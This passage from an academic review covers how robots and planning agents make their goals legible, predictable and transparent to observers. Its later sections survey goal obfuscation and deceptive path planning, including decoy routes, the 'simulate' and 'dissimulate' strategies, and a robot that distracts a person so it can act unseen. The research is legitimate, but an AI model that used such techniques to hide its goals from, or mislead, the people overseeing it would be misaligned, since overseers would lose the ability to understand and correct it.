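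One influential source is the Principles of Robotics, which a British research council published in 2011. Under the fourth principle, a robot's "machine nature should be transparent" so that it doesn't deceive vulnerable users. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, point out that a manufacturer could satisfy this wording by putting technical documents online, where many users would never find or understand them. They also discuss robots that alert the user after detecting their own abnormal behavior, but a robot may fail to recognize that it is misbehaving.

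Their own definition is more demanding and requires that users be able to ask at any time for an accurate and understandable account of the robot's abilities, goals, progress, sensory inputs and reliability, and of any unexpected events. The right amount of detail depends on the user. A developer may want to trace each decision to the sensor reading that triggered it, while someone without technical training may get more from a summary.

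Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested a live display of this kind on R5, a small tracked robot that searches for people. R5 has six built-in priorities, such as sleeping to save its battery, avoiding obstacles and detecting humans, and the display highlights the active ones. In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot, about half of them with the display. In the second, 55 adults watched the robot itself at a science center, with the display on or off. Participants then explained in their own words what the robot was doing and why. A researcher scored the answers for accuracy without knowing which group each person was in.

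| | Video, no display | Video, display | In person, no display | In person, display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |

Both improvements in accuracy are statistically significant, but people's sense that they understood the objective rose significantly only in person. Even with the display, some participants with science or engineering degrees badly misunderstood the objective. One thought the robot was mapping the area and might throw something into a bucket. The display had readable labels for the priorities, so some of the improvement may have come from reading the words "Detect Human" rather than from seeing how the robot chose its actions. Wortham's thesis, *Using other minds*, reports that a spoken account of the robot's internal state also helped people understand the robot.

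The grid robot's one move right conveys its goal but gives the observer no access to its decisions. They still don't know about the carpet, and the corridor will puzzle them. In the blocks example, a display of the robot's decisions would reveal that it stacked ASH purely to influence the observer, which its behavior doesn't reveal. MacNally and colleagues leave open whether people would interpret such actions differently if they knew the robot was trying to communicate.

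### Keeping an operator informed

Research on military robots and other automated systems focuses on operators, who have to decide when to rely on an agent and when to overrule it. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, define transparency as a quality of the interface, namely how well it helps an operator understand the agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. They divide the information into three levels:

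1. The agent's current state, goals and proposed actions.
2. Its reasons, and the constraints it has taken into account.
3. What it expects to happen, including the chance of failure and how uncertain it is.

An operator doesn't always need all three. An operator in a hurry may be able to decide from the proposed action and its likely outcome alone. Chen and colleagues also stress that more transparency shouldn't always lead to more trust. A good interface should make the operator trust an unreliable agent less.

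A later review, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), describes an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which an agent suggested plans for several unmanned vehicles and participants chose among them. Participants were best at accepting good suggestions and rejecting bad ones when they had all three levels of information, and they took no longer to decide. In a replication with a slightly different interface, participants again performed best with the most information but responded more slowly.

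More information can also lead people to choose worse. In another experiment in the review, an agent recommended changes to a convoy's route. Participants who had little other information chose better when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead. When the agent also said how old its information was ("1 hour"), they did about as badly as with no reason. The reviewers suspect that people found the time hard to interpret.

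This kind of transparency only helps people who can see the interface. An operator with a screen may know the robot's goal, its reasons and its chance of success, while a person standing next to the robot knows none of these. Anyone who sees the grid robot move right can infer its goal, but the move doesn't show whether the robot will reach it.

Robots can also address bystanders directly. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) treats transparency as a general aim and uses "legibility" for how correctly people interpret a robot's signals, even when those signals are lights or speech. With 100 people online and 139 in a museum, the study compared colored lights with a small humanoid robot, mounted on the main one, that spoke and gestured. People generally found speech and gestures more legible, and the lights in particular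 were harder to understand in the museum than on video. This fits MacNally and colleagues' concern about codes that observers don't share. A pulsing red light, for example, could mean either a fault inside the robot or an object blocking its path.

### Disclosure as something to measure

A standard needs a definition that an assessor can check. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft of a standard, IEEE 7001, that treats transparency as a measurable and testable property of autonomous systems. It sets separate levels for five groups:

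- users
- the general public and bystanders
- agencies that certify safety
- accident investigators
- lawyers and expert witnesses

The draft's approach is useful because these groups need different things at different times. An investigator needs a reliable record after an accident, while a bystander needs to know what the robot is doing now. Winfield and colleagues demonstrate the levels by specifying and assessing fictional systems, which shows how an assessment would work but not whether people better understand robots that reach higher levels.

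With separate levels, a robot can be highly transparent to one group and not to another. If the grid robot kept a complete log of its costs and decisions, an investigator could later discover the carpet and explain every trip through the corridor. The log would not help someone crossing the floor who needed to know whether the robot was going to A or B. That person could tell from one move to the right, even if the robot kept no log.

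## What each property presupposes, and which implies which

Legible and transparent behavior differ mainly in how long the goal has to stay clear. Most other differences among the four properties come from what the observer knows in advance and what they have to infer. In their taxonomy, Chakraborti and colleagues describe all the properties in the same few terms, which makes these differences visible.

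### The ingredients of the taxonomy

There are two planning problems, the one the agent has and the one the observer thinks the agent has. An observer who is unsure of the goal considers several problems, one for each possible goal. An observation model specifies what the observer sees when the agent acts, which may be the action itself or a signal that several actions share.

The last ingredient is a standard for what counts as a solution. An observer with an optimal standard accepts only lowest-cost plans, and one with a satisficing standard accepts any plan that is good enough. An observer with a complete standard considers a goal possible if at least one plan would reach it and fit what they have seen. Chakraborti and colleagues note that these standards can overlap and that others are possible.

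Each property is then a condition on a prefix. In every case, some completion has to reach the agent's goal in the agent's own model. The conditions on the observer's side differ:

- For explicability, at least one completion has to be a solution in the observer's model.
- For predictability, as few completions as possible should be solutions there.
- For legibility, as few goals as possible should have a completion that is a solution there.

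In the 2018 version, Chakraborti and colleagues add that explicability is mainly about the prefix, predictability about the remainder, and legibility about the goal. The table compares the properties as researchers have usually studied them. Transparency has its own row, although the taxonomy equates it with legibility.

| Property | Observer's model of the agent | Goals considered | What the observer infers | When | Observer's standard |
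|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicability | May differ from the agent's | One | Whether the behavior fits expectations | Online or offline | Optimal, or learned from people |
| Predictability | Usually matches the agent's | One | The rest of the plan | Online | Optimal, satisficing or complete |
| Legibility | Usually matches, apart from the goal | Several | The goal | Mostly online | Optimal, noisy or complete |
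| Transparency | Matches, apart from the goal | Several | The goal, up to a threshold | Online | Depends on the observer stereotype |

### Whose model, and which goal

*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* sets out the competing assumptions about the observer's model. Work on legibility assumes the observer has several hypotheses about the agent, one of which is true. Work on predictability assumes the observer has a single hypothesis that matches the agent's model, while work on explicability assumes a single hypothesis that may be wrong.

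The carpet on the grid shows why these assumptions differ. If the observer knew about the carpet, they would expect the robot's best plan, and the robot could be explicable without giving up that plan. Explicability is therefore only a problem when the models differ. Predictability also suffers when the models differ, because the observer can be certain of the wrong continuation. After two moves right, the observer expects the robot to go straight up column 2, but it turns into the corridor.

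Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that people will need explicable behavior less as they get used to an agent's quirks, but will still need legible and predictable behavior to coordinate with it. The grid example partly supports this. To an observer who knows about the carpet, the corridor is the only optimal route to B, so they can foresee the whole trip before it starts if they also know the goal. If they don't, they still have to wait for a move to the right.

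The goal the observer takes as known doesn't have to be the agent's real one. Suppose someone has sent the grid robot to B, but the robot's real goal is the top of the corridor at (3,4), which it reaches by way of B. Its first six moves are what the observer expects, so they are explicable even though the observer is wrong about the goal. Similarly, the taxonomy allows legibility when the agent's exact goal is missing from the goal set, as long as it corresponds to one of the goals there. For example, an observer who is only wondering which of two desks a robot is going to can learn the answer without thinking of the particular drawer it is heading for.

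What counts as a goal also depends on the level of description. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a household robot cooking with a person picks up a knife. If the robot's behavior is legible, the person can infer that it is going to slice vegetables, and if it is predictable, the person can foresee the order in which it will slice them. But if we treated each order as a separate goal, foreseeing the order would become a problem of legibility. The hallway study similarly included ways of passing a pedestrian in its set of goals.

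Even so, the two inferences usually differ in difficulty. Fisac and colleagues note that a legible agent uses one of many possible action sequences to indicate one of a few goals, whereas a predictable agent uses one action sequence to indicate another. On the grid, an observer inferring the goal has two options, but an observer inferring the route to B has 15 shortest routes to choose from.

### How good a planner the observer is

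Explicability is a meaningful property only if the observer expects the agent to plan reasonably well. If the observer accepted every plan that works, the corridor would be explicable, and so would any route that wandered back and forth before reaching B.

The same tolerance makes legibility hard to achieve, because the observer can't rule out a goal until the agent can no longer reach it. On the grid, the robot can still reach every goal until it stops. A goal can become unreachable sooner if some moves are irreversible. In *A Bayesian Account*, an office robot that can't move up passes the mail on its way to the coffee. It can no longer reach the mail after that, so even an observer who accepts any plan can rule out the mail as its goal.

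Chakraborti and colleagues found surprisingly little work on how well observers plan. Nearly all the studies they reviewed assume that observers are perfectly rational. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest instead limiting how far ahead or how long the modeled observer can think. Observer models learned from people's judgments probably already reflect such limits, but people's expectations about tasks differ so much that a model learned from a crowd may not fit the person watching.

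### Every combination is possible

Once the robot has moved, none of explicability, predictability and legibility guarantees another, and the grid has a prefix for each of the eight combinations of having or lacking them. In the table, a prefix is explicable if it can still become a six-move route to B, and predictable if there is only one shortest way to reach B from the robot's current position. Both columns are for an observer who knows the goal. The last column is for an observer who doesn't, and a prefix is legible if Dragan and Srinivasa's formula gives B a probability of at least 0.85.

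| Moves so far | Explicable? | Predictable? (shortest completions) | Legible? (probability of B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | Yes | Yes (1) | Yes (0.98) |
| Right | Yes | No (5) | Yes (0.88) |
| Up four times | Yes | Yes (1) | No (0.50) |
| Up, up | Yes | No (6) | No (0.50) |
| Right three times, up | No | Yes (1) | Yes (0.98) |
| Right, left, right | No | No (5) | Yes (0.88) |
| Right, left, up four times | No | Yes (1) | No (0.50) |
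| Right, left | No | No (15) | No (0.50) |

Explicable behavior need not be legible or predictable. Two moves up are explicable to an observer who has sent the robot to B, but they leave six ways to continue and give no hint of the goal to anyone who doesn't know it. Chakraborti and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the agent explains itself partway through a plan. The explanation can make the whole plan explicable, but the observer could not have foreseen that the agent would stop to give one.

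The corridor is the opposite case. The robot has clearly gone out of its way, yet there is only one sensible way to continue, and it leads to B. In a similar example from the taxonomy, a robot avoids the direct route because its outstretched arm might hit a wall. The observer doesn't know about this risk, so the longer route is inexplicable, but it is completely predictable after the first move.

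Like this example, the two inexplicable prefixes that the table calls predictable rely on a loose reading of the taxonomy's formula, in which the observer forgets the detour and predicts how the agent will continue from its present position. The two it calls legible are legible only if the observer never doubts their own model. Sreedharan and colleagues later argued that inexplicable plans are illegible without that assumption.

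After four moves up, an observer who already knows that the goal is B can confidently predict the last two moves. To an observer who doesn't know the goal, A and B are equally likely, so the last two moves are as likely to go left as right.

An observer can sometimes foresee an agent's route without knowing its goal. In *A Bayesian Account*, the office robot takes five steps that are neither explicable nor legible. From there, its routes to the coffee and the mail follow the same path, so the observer can keep out of its way without knowing what it will pick up.

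### When one property does bring another

Before the robot moves, any predictable plan is also explicable, because at that point an observer can predict only a plan they would expect for the goal. This holds even for an observer who has seen the robot take the corridor every day, since they then expect it to take the corridor. But an explicable plan may not be predictable. On the grid, all 15 shortest routes are explicable before the first move, and none is predictable.

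Dragan and Srinivasa observe that expected motion is also legible when only one goal explains it. If A were at (−2,0) and B at (2,0), every efficient route to B would begin with a move right and every efficient route to A with a move left. The expected behavior would then reveal the goal without exaggeration. Dragan and Srinivasa think this is why many people assumed that a robot that moves as expected also makes its intentions clear. The assumption fails when efficient routes to different goals begin the same way, as they do on the actual grid.

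A prefix that is legible enough also completes a transparent task, because the probability of the true goal has passed the threshold. A transparent task can be complete even if the goal is no longer clear, as with the robot that goes right and then left. MacNally and colleagues also let the agent stray any distance from its goal while conveying it, whereas the taxonomy requires that some completion of the prefix still reach the goal. This difference rarely matters if the observer shares the agent's model and reasons about costs, because such an observer would stop believing in a goal that the agent had made unreachable.

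### Why a verdict can reverse

Chakraborti and colleagues say that the beginning of an agent's behavior can go from inexplicable to explicable, or the reverse, as the observer sees what the agent does next. This may happen because the observer is an imperfect planner or because they revise their model of the agent while watching.

The verdict can get worse even if the observer plans perfectly and never changes their mind. Moving right twice is explicable, for example, but moving right a third time isn't. Once no completion of the prefix is an expected plan, further moves can't change the verdict back for this observer, because any completion of the longer prefix is also a completion of the shorter one.

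A recovery is possible if the observer plans imperfectly. Suppose the observer has overlooked that the robot can travel along the top row, and thinks it must go right before going up. Four moves up look like a mistake until the robot turns right and the observer realizes that this route is as short as the others. The observer can also recover by revising their model. Someone who sees the robot turn into the corridor may guess that something slows it down elsewhere, and the detour then makes sense in retrospect.

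The taxonomy also allows for a more pessimistic observer, who calls a prefix explicable only if all its completions are expected plans. With a fixed model and perfect planning, this observer's verdict can only improve, because each move rules out some of the unexpected completions. On the grid, the observer wouldn't call the prefix explicable until the robot reached B, because before then the robot could still make a detour.

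Predictability can rise and fall even if nothing about the observer changes. As the robot heads for the corridor, the number of shortest completions drops from 15 to 5 to 1. At (3,0) it goes back up to 2, because stepping left and going up column 2 would be as short as taking the corridor from there. One move later it is 1 again, so the observer is sure of the route twice, but of a different route each time.

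The probability of a goal can also go up and down, as when the robot retraces its steps. But if the observer counts only the goals that still have an optimal plan, a goal that has dropped out can return only if the observer has made a mistake or revised their model.

### Judging behavior after it ends

Explicability applies to finished behavior as well as behavior in progress, because an observer can compare a complete plan with the plans they expected. Predictability, as Chakraborti and colleagues define it, applies only while the behavior is in progress (online). Legibility still applies afterward (offline) but usually matters much less, because the final state reveals the goal. Whether the grid robot goes up or right first, someone who later reads the record of its trip will see that it stopped at B. Going right first helps only an observer who has to act before the robot gets there.

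The final state doesn't always reveal an agent's goal, because one state can satisfy several goals. Suppose a robot's goal is either to put block A on block B or to put block B on block C. If it builds a tower with A on B and B on C, the observer can't tell which goal it had. A robot whose goal was only to put A on B could make this clear by leaving B on the table.

The observer may also be unable to see the final state. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, study an observer who has the same model as the agent but receives only partial signals, after the plan has ended. In their blocks example, sensors report whether the gripper lifted a block from the table or from another block, but not which block it lifted. The observer works out every final state that fits the signals. A plan is j-legible if at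 most j of the possible goals hold in these states.

In a demonstration, a robot has to add sugar to a cup while a person wonders whether it is adding sugar or salt. The robot can reach an unlabeled container of sugar, but the legible plan is to ask the person to pass a labeled one. The request gets the person's attention, and they can read on the label what goes into the cup.

Such a plan may not exist. When at most three of the five possible goals could remain at the end, there was no solution to 3 of 15 block-stacking problems and 1 of 10 problems in which a robot carries objects between rooms.

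Kulkarni and colleagues also describe a robot that can build either a chair or a table. It starts with the seat, because both have legs and only the seat tells them apart. This order helps an observer who is watching the robot work, but it makes no difference in the offline setting that Kulkarni and colleagues use, where the observer will find the seat in the record whether it came first or last.

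Chakraborti and colleagues also define something close to offline predictability. If the observer knows the goal but sees only partial signals, several plans may fit what they saw. A plan is m-similar if at least m plans fit and no two of these differ by more than a set distance, so the observer knows roughly what the agent did. They list this under predictability, despite saying that predictability has no offline version. It also doesn't fit their formula, which favors as few completions as possible, because an m-similar plan needs at least two plans that fit. If only one plan fit, the observer would know exactly what the agent did, but the plan would not be m-similar.

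### Where the taxonomy falls short

The taxonomy also classifies Dragan and colleagues' 2013 notion of predictability as predictability in its own sense, although that notion is closer to the taxonomy's definition of explicability. The classification matters little when a hand reaches through empty space, because people both expect and can foresee the single lowest-cost path. It matters more on the grid, where 15 routes tie for lowest cost.

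Dragan and Srinivasa show that predictability and legibility can conflict, but what they call predictability is explicability in the taxonomy's terms. Chakraborti and colleagues worry that predictable behavior can leave a human partner little room to plan around it, and they cite Dragan's tea-making study as consistent with this worry. But the "predictable" robot in that study moved efficiently and was not designed to make its later movements easy to foresee from its early ones, so the study is evidence that legible motion helps more than efficient motion. Fisac and colleagues did test behavior designed to be foreseeable, and people worked better with it.

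Counting completions and goals is another weakness, because a count treats likely and unlikely completions alike and ignores what the observer needs to know. Suppose someone wants to walk along the bottom row of the grid. Once the robot has moved up, it can't come back down, so the way is clear. The robot still has ten shortest completions to B, but the person has no reason to care which one it takes. Chakraborti and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest replacing the count with a function that reflects how much each plan or goal matters to the observer.

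Another flaw in the count used for legibility is that the true goal need not be among the goals that remain. For an observer who expects only shortest routes, two moves right leave B as the only possible goal, and a third leaves none. Since a lower count means greater legibility, the third move counts as more legible even though it leaves the observer with no explanation. This can't happen to Kulkarni and colleagues' observer, who shares the agent's model and accepts every plan that fits the signals, so the true goal always remains possible.

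The taxonomy's largest gap is that it never treats uncertainty about the goal and uncertainty about the plan together. Chakraborti and colleagues knew of no work that did, and asked what explicability and predictability would mean for an observer who doesn't know the goal. If the grid robot starts by going left, the move is a detour on the way to B but a normal start toward A, so it would surprise someone who has sent the robot to B but not someone who thinks it might be going to A. The taxonomy covers only the first observer, who knows the goal. Sreedharan and colleagues later gave this gap as a reason for a more general framework, in which the observer weighs predictions from several models of the agent.

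It is also unclear what an observer should assume after inexplicable behavior. The calculations of predictability and legibility treat the robot as efficient from the corridor onward, although in the observer's model an efficient robot would never have gone there. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to model an observer who no longer believes the agent is rational.

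## Hiding goals and plans: the inverse problems

An agent sometimes has good reason to hide its goal from an observer. In *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), Masters and Sardina imagine a convoy taking an important passenger to one of five places while an enemy waits to send an assassin to the right one. Like a legible robot, the convoy has to predict what an observer would infer from each turn, but it tries to reveal as little as possible about its destination.

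Chakraborti and colleagues define two hiding problems as inverses of problems already in their taxonomy. In goal obfuscation, the inverse of legibility, the agent tries to leave as many goals as possible open in the observer's model. In plan obfuscation, the inverse of predictability, the observer knows the goal, and the agent tries to leave as many completions of the plan as possible open. In both cases, the agent must still reach its own goal. Research on hiding generally assumes that the agent and observer share a model, except for what the observer can see, so for the grid robot we can ignore the carpet and let every move cost 1.

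The robot can hide its goal for most of the trip without taking a detour. After four moves up, A and B still have a probability of 0.5 each, and the observer learns the goal only when the robot turns right, two moves from the end. Going up first also makes the route harder to predict for an observer who already knows the goal, because it leaves ten of the 15 shortest routes open, while going right first leaves five.

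The two aims conflict near the top. After three moves up, three shortest completions remain. If the agent then moves up again, the goal stays hidden but only one of them is left. If it moves right instead, two are left but the probability of B rises to 0.88.

### An observer who receives only signals

An observer who can see everything finds out the agent's goal when the agent stops. If the observer sees less, the agent may be able to hide its goal even after the plan ends. Kulkarni and colleagues' offline version of legibility relies on partial signals, and they treat hiding and revealing as variants of one problem.

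The framework consists of a planning domain, a set of candidate goals, a set of signals, and a function that assigns one signal to each combination of an action and the state it leads to. Several combinations can share a signal. An eavesdropper who measures the time between keystrokes, for example, receives signals that narrow down a password without showing the keys. The observer knows everything in the framework except which candidate goal is the true one.

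The observer's belief is the set of states the agent could be in. After each signal, the observer takes every state in the old belief, considers every action possible there, and keeps the resulting states that would have produced the signal. Kulkarni and colleagues define four types of plan by what the observer can conclude at the end.

| Plan | Purpose | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| k-ambiguous | Hide the goal | At least k candidate goals are possible in the final belief |
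| j-legible | Reveal the goal | At most j candidate goals are possible in the final belief |
| ℓ-diverse | Hide the plan | At least ℓ plans fit the signals, and every two are at least a distance d apart |
| m-similar | Reveal the plan | At least m plans fit the signals, and every two are at most a distance d apart |

The distances are the ones Kulkarni's group used for explicability, based on actions, causal links or sequences of states.

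Suppose a sensor on the grid reports only whether each of the robot's moves is up or sideways. Any shortest route to B produces the same signals as its mirror image, which ends at A, so the route is 2-ambiguous. But someone who knows that the robot went to B can reconstruct its whole route, because both sideways moves must have been to the right.

A sensor that covers only the top row does the reverse. If the robot goes right twice and then up, the observer gets five blank signals and then sees it at B. The goal is obvious, but ten shortest routes fit the signals. Even the two most similar routes have an action distance of 0.5, so the plan is well hidden.

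### Searching through beliefs

The planner tracks the agent's actual state and the observer's belief as a pair, and always continues from the pair that it estimates is closest to success. To hide a goal, it uses the estimated distance from the actual state to the true goal plus the estimated distance from the belief to the decoys. To reveal a goal, it subtracts the estimated distance to the goals that should be ruled out. It stops when the true goal holds and the belief meets the condition for k or j.

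In the first round, the search treats two combinations as duplicates if they have the same actual state, even when their beliefs differ, so it may discard a plan it needs. Each later round takes one more state from the belief into account. If a solution exists, some round will find it.

This can take a very long time. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable plan exists, either to hide a goal or to reveal it, is EXPSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems solvable with memory exponential in the size of the problem. It is hard because there are so many possible beliefs. With n yes-or-no facts, there can be 2<sup>n</sup> states, and since a belief is a set of states, there can be 2 to the power of 2<sup>n</sup> beliefs. Even the grid's 30 cells allow about a billion beliefs.

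They tested the planner on 15 block-stacking problems, 10 storage problems and 10 problems in which a robot with a gripper carries objects between rooms. Each problem had five candidate goals. A plan that hid its goal had to leave all five goals possible, and one that revealed it could leave at most three. The table shows average times in seconds, with ranges for the three distances.

| Domain | Hide the goal | Reveal the goal | Hide the plan | Reveal the plan |
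|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 32 | 204 | 123–571 | 60–81 |
| Storage | 38 | 14 | 88–228 | 32–39 |
| Gripper | 56 | 383 | 150–593 | 315–350 |

Hiding a goal was faster than revealing it in two of the three domains, which Kulkarni and colleagues explain by the difficulty of conveying a goal to an observer without explicit communication. They ran only the first round of the search, so a full search might solve the few problems they call unsolvable.

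Plans that hid the goal were longer on average than plans that revealed it: 9.3 steps against 6.9 for blocks, 7.8 against 5.3 for storage, and 6.9 against 6.8 for the gripper. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute this to "time-wasting" actions, but one of their examples suggests that part of the cause is their search, which doesn't look for the shortest plan. A robot has to put block A on block B, and the decoy goals are B on C and D on C. The sensors report what type of action the robot took but not which block it moved. The ordinary plan takes six actions. The planner's 3-ambiguous plan takes twelve, but eight would have been enough. After the first six, the robot could put C on D, which produces the same signals as putting D on C, or as putting B on C if A had gone somewhere else. In the other four actions, the robot picks up two blocks and puts them down again, which achieves nothing.

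In another version of their sugar and salt demonstration, the robot hides its goal. It asks the person to stir, to distract them, and then uses the unlabeled container. The planner assumes that this request distracts people, but the demonstration doesn't test that.

### Privacy and security

Obfuscation is also called privacy. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2016), in *Privacy Preserving Plans in Partially Observable Environments*, study agents that follow paths that could lead to several goals, to hide their own goal from an observer with incomplete and possibly noisy sensors. They build on a measure called worst case distinctiveness, the maximum number of steps an agent can take before it reveals its goal. This number is four for an observer who sees the whole grid and expects shortest routes.

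The measure describes an environment instead of a particular plan. It comes from goal recognition design, in which a designer changes the environment so that agents reveal their goals sooner. A wall directly above the robot's starting cell would reduce the measure to zero, because the robot would have to move left or right first.

An agent can use the same analysis to hide its goal. As Kulkarni and colleagues describe the method, the agent picks as a decoy the candidate goal whose path shares the longest stretch with the path to its real goal. This uses only one decoy and hides the goal for only part of the plan, whereas a k-ambiguous plan can use several decoys and still hides the goal at the end. But if the observer can see where the agent stops, the agent can hide its goal only for part of the way.

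A plan that is consistent with several goals can still reveal the true one if the observer has the planning program. Suppose the grid robot always moves toward the false goal first, so it goes left if its goal is B and right if its goal is A. An observer who runs the program with each goal will see that the robot only starts left when its goal is B.

Chakraborti and colleagues call obfuscation secure if the planner produces the same signals whichever possible goal it is given as the real one. Going up four times is secure because the robot does it for either goal. With the sensor that can't tell left from right, the whole trip can be secure, because four moves up and two sideways reach either goal. Security is a stricter condition than privacy, so every secure plan is also private.

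Kulkarni and colleagues' planner is insecure because it always gives the same output for the same problem. They suggest adding random noise to the search, but this would help only if each goal then led to the observed signals about equally often. Chakraborti and colleagues propose a more reliable change, in which the planner takes a sequence of signals that fits a decoy goal and makes the agent's own plan produce the same signals.

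### Showing the false and hiding the real

The convoy can deceive the assassin in two ways, which Masters and Sardina name with terms from general theories of deception, including J. Bowyer Bell's. It can dissimulate, which means hiding the real, so that the assassin doesn't know where to go but may still guess correctly. Or it can simulate, which means showing the false, and if this succeeds the assassin goes to the wrong place.

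In one experiment, drones on a simulated reconnaissance mission flew over every road that could carry military traffic, so an observer could not tell which road mattered. In another, robots modeled on squirrels visited empty food stores when they thought a competitor was watching, and kept their food for longer as a result.

*A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) uses the words in the same way. The text of the 2018 taxonomy swaps them and describes simulation as hiding the truth, but its table gives dissimulation as another name for goal obfuscation, which agrees with Masters and Sardina.

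Masters and Sardina call a step truthful if the true goal is more probable than every other goal after it, and deceptive otherwise. Dissimulation requires only that a false goal tie with the true one, while simulation requires a false goal to be strictly more probable. They count simulation as a form of dissimulation because a false belief also hides the truth. The grid robot can use either form of deception.

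| Route to B | Extra moves | Lowest probability of B | Legibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up four times, right twice | 0 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Left, up four times, right three times | 2 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Left twice, up four times, right four times | 4 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Moving left once reduces the probability of B to 0.12 and makes the trip two moves longer. Going up first adds no moves, but the observer will still guess B half the time.

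### How long deception can last

Masters and Sardina judge a path mainly by its last deceptive point, after which the true goal stays ahead until the end. Counting the steps up to this point would reward an agent for circling a decoy a hundred times. They instead measure how much of the necessary work the agent has done when it gets there:

path completion = cheapest cost from the start to the true goal − cheapest cost from here to the true goal

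Masters and Sardina assume an observer who compares how much closer the agent has come to each goal, regardless of its route. This is Dragan and Srinivasa's formula without the cost so far, which cancels anyway. It ranks goals in the same order as Ramírez and Geffner's formula unless every optimal path to some goal includes the observed steps. Masters and Sardina consider that exception unrealistic, but a goal straight above the grid robot's starting cell would be an example.

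Let *a* be the cheapest cost from the start to the true goal, *b* the cheapest cost from the start to a decoy, and *c* the cheapest cost between the two goals. Somewhere on the cheapest path between the goals, the observer finds them equally likely. If this point is at a distance *r* from the true goal, it is at a distance *c* − *r* from the decoy, and the two goals are tied when

*r* − *a* = (*c* − *r*) − *b*

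which gives

*r* = (*c* + *a* − *b*) / 2

If there are several decoys, the smallest *r* applies. Masters and Sardina prove that no path can remain deceptive closer to the true goal than this distance. On the grid, *a* and *b* are 6 and *c* is 4, so *r* is 2. The route that goes up first reaches this limit, since the robot is two moves from B when it turns. The two routes that go left first have the same last deceptive point. Their detours make the observer more confident in the wrong goal but don't delay the discovery.

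Masters and Sardina compared four ways of reaching the limit on 50 problems based on video game maps, each with several possible goals:

- Decoy first: go to the decoy, then to the true goal.
- Direct: go straight to the point where the goals are tied, then to the true goal.
- Biased: do the same, but favor the decoy's side wherever there is a choice.
- Pruned: do the same as the direct strategy, but avoid every truthful step on the way.

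The last two columns give the percentage of paths that were deceptive halfway to the limit and just before it.

| Strategy | Average cost | Deceptive halfway | Deceptive just before the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| Decoy first | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Direct | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| Biased | 245.6 | 72% | 70% |
| Pruned | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

The pruned paths were as deceptive as the trips to the decoy but were only 15% longer than the shortest path, while the decoy trips were 74% longer. They took about 700 times as long to compute as the direct paths because the program checked the probabilities at each step. For a familiar map, it could calculate those probabilities in advance.

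The results probably overstate how well the decoy strategy works. A person who sees the agent reach the decoy and keep going knows at once that it was headed somewhere else. The simulated observer uses only the agent's current position, so it remains deceived for much of the way back.

Most research of this kind concerns paths and motion. Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues extend it to other planning tasks in *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*. Their methods use landmarks, which every plan for a goal must include, and centroids, which are states close on average to all the possible goals.

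### How exact is the inverse?

When legibility is measured by the number of goals the observer considers possible, the taxonomy reverses it by maximizing that number instead of minimizing it. This hides the agent's goal but doesn't mislead the observer about it. If the observer expects shortest routes, an agent heading for B can mislead by first moving left, which rules out B and leaves only A. The count is then one, the same as for a perfectly legible plan, so a planner that maximizes the count will avoid this move. Chakraborti and colleagues say that a deceptive plan is always obfuscating, but this one isn't by their own formula.

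Reversing the probability score rewards misleading the observer rather than keeping them uncertain. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) defines illegibility as 1 minus legibility. By that measure, the grid robot scores higher going left than up, because the score falls as the probability of B rises and gives no bonus for a tie. Dragan points out in the thesis that when there are only two goals, minimizing legibility is the same as maximizing the decoy's probability. To keep the observer uncertain, an agent needs a different objective, such as keeping the goals equally likely or maximizing the entropy of the observer's belief.

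The observer's uncertainty alone is a poor objective, though. Miura and Zilberstein note that an agent can remain obscure by doing nothing, so the planner also has to reward progress on the task.

Kulkarni and colleagues' categories aren't strict opposites either, because they depend on thresholds. A plan that leaves three of five goals possible is both 3-ambiguous and 3-legible. In their experiments, the plans that fit the signals had to be at least 0.25 apart to hide the agent's plan and at most 0.5 apart to reveal it. If three plans fit the signals and each is 0.4 from the others, the agent's plan meets both conditions.

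Explicability has no clear opposite, and the taxonomy doesn't include one. Unexpected behavior can still reveal the agent's goal, as the inexplicable corridor route reveals B. An agent with something to hide usually benefits from looking normal. Going up first hides the goal because it is an ordinary way to begin a trip to either one.

### Do people fall for it?

In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) began by asking six people and a professional animator to draw deceptive paths for a dot. In two thirds of the main cases, the six people made the dot exaggerate its movement toward the wrong goal. They made it switch between the goals in 14% of cases, move plainly to the wrong goal and then to the right one in 7%, and keep its goal ambiguous in about 5%. The few remaining ideas included moving as if the robot were broken.

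Three of these strategies became objectives for the motion planner. Exaggeration maximizes the probability of the decoy over the whole movement, switching favors each goal in turn, and ambiguity minimizes the difference between the two goals' probabilities.

In one study, 234 people saw the first part of a dot's path and guessed where the dot was going. The planner's exaggerated path, the animator's path and a typical participant's path all deceived more people than a straight line did. Of these three, viewers worked out the goal of the planner's path earliest, and 65% chose the correct goal near the end. The most successful path came from a participant who had made the dot hover around the decoy before it left.

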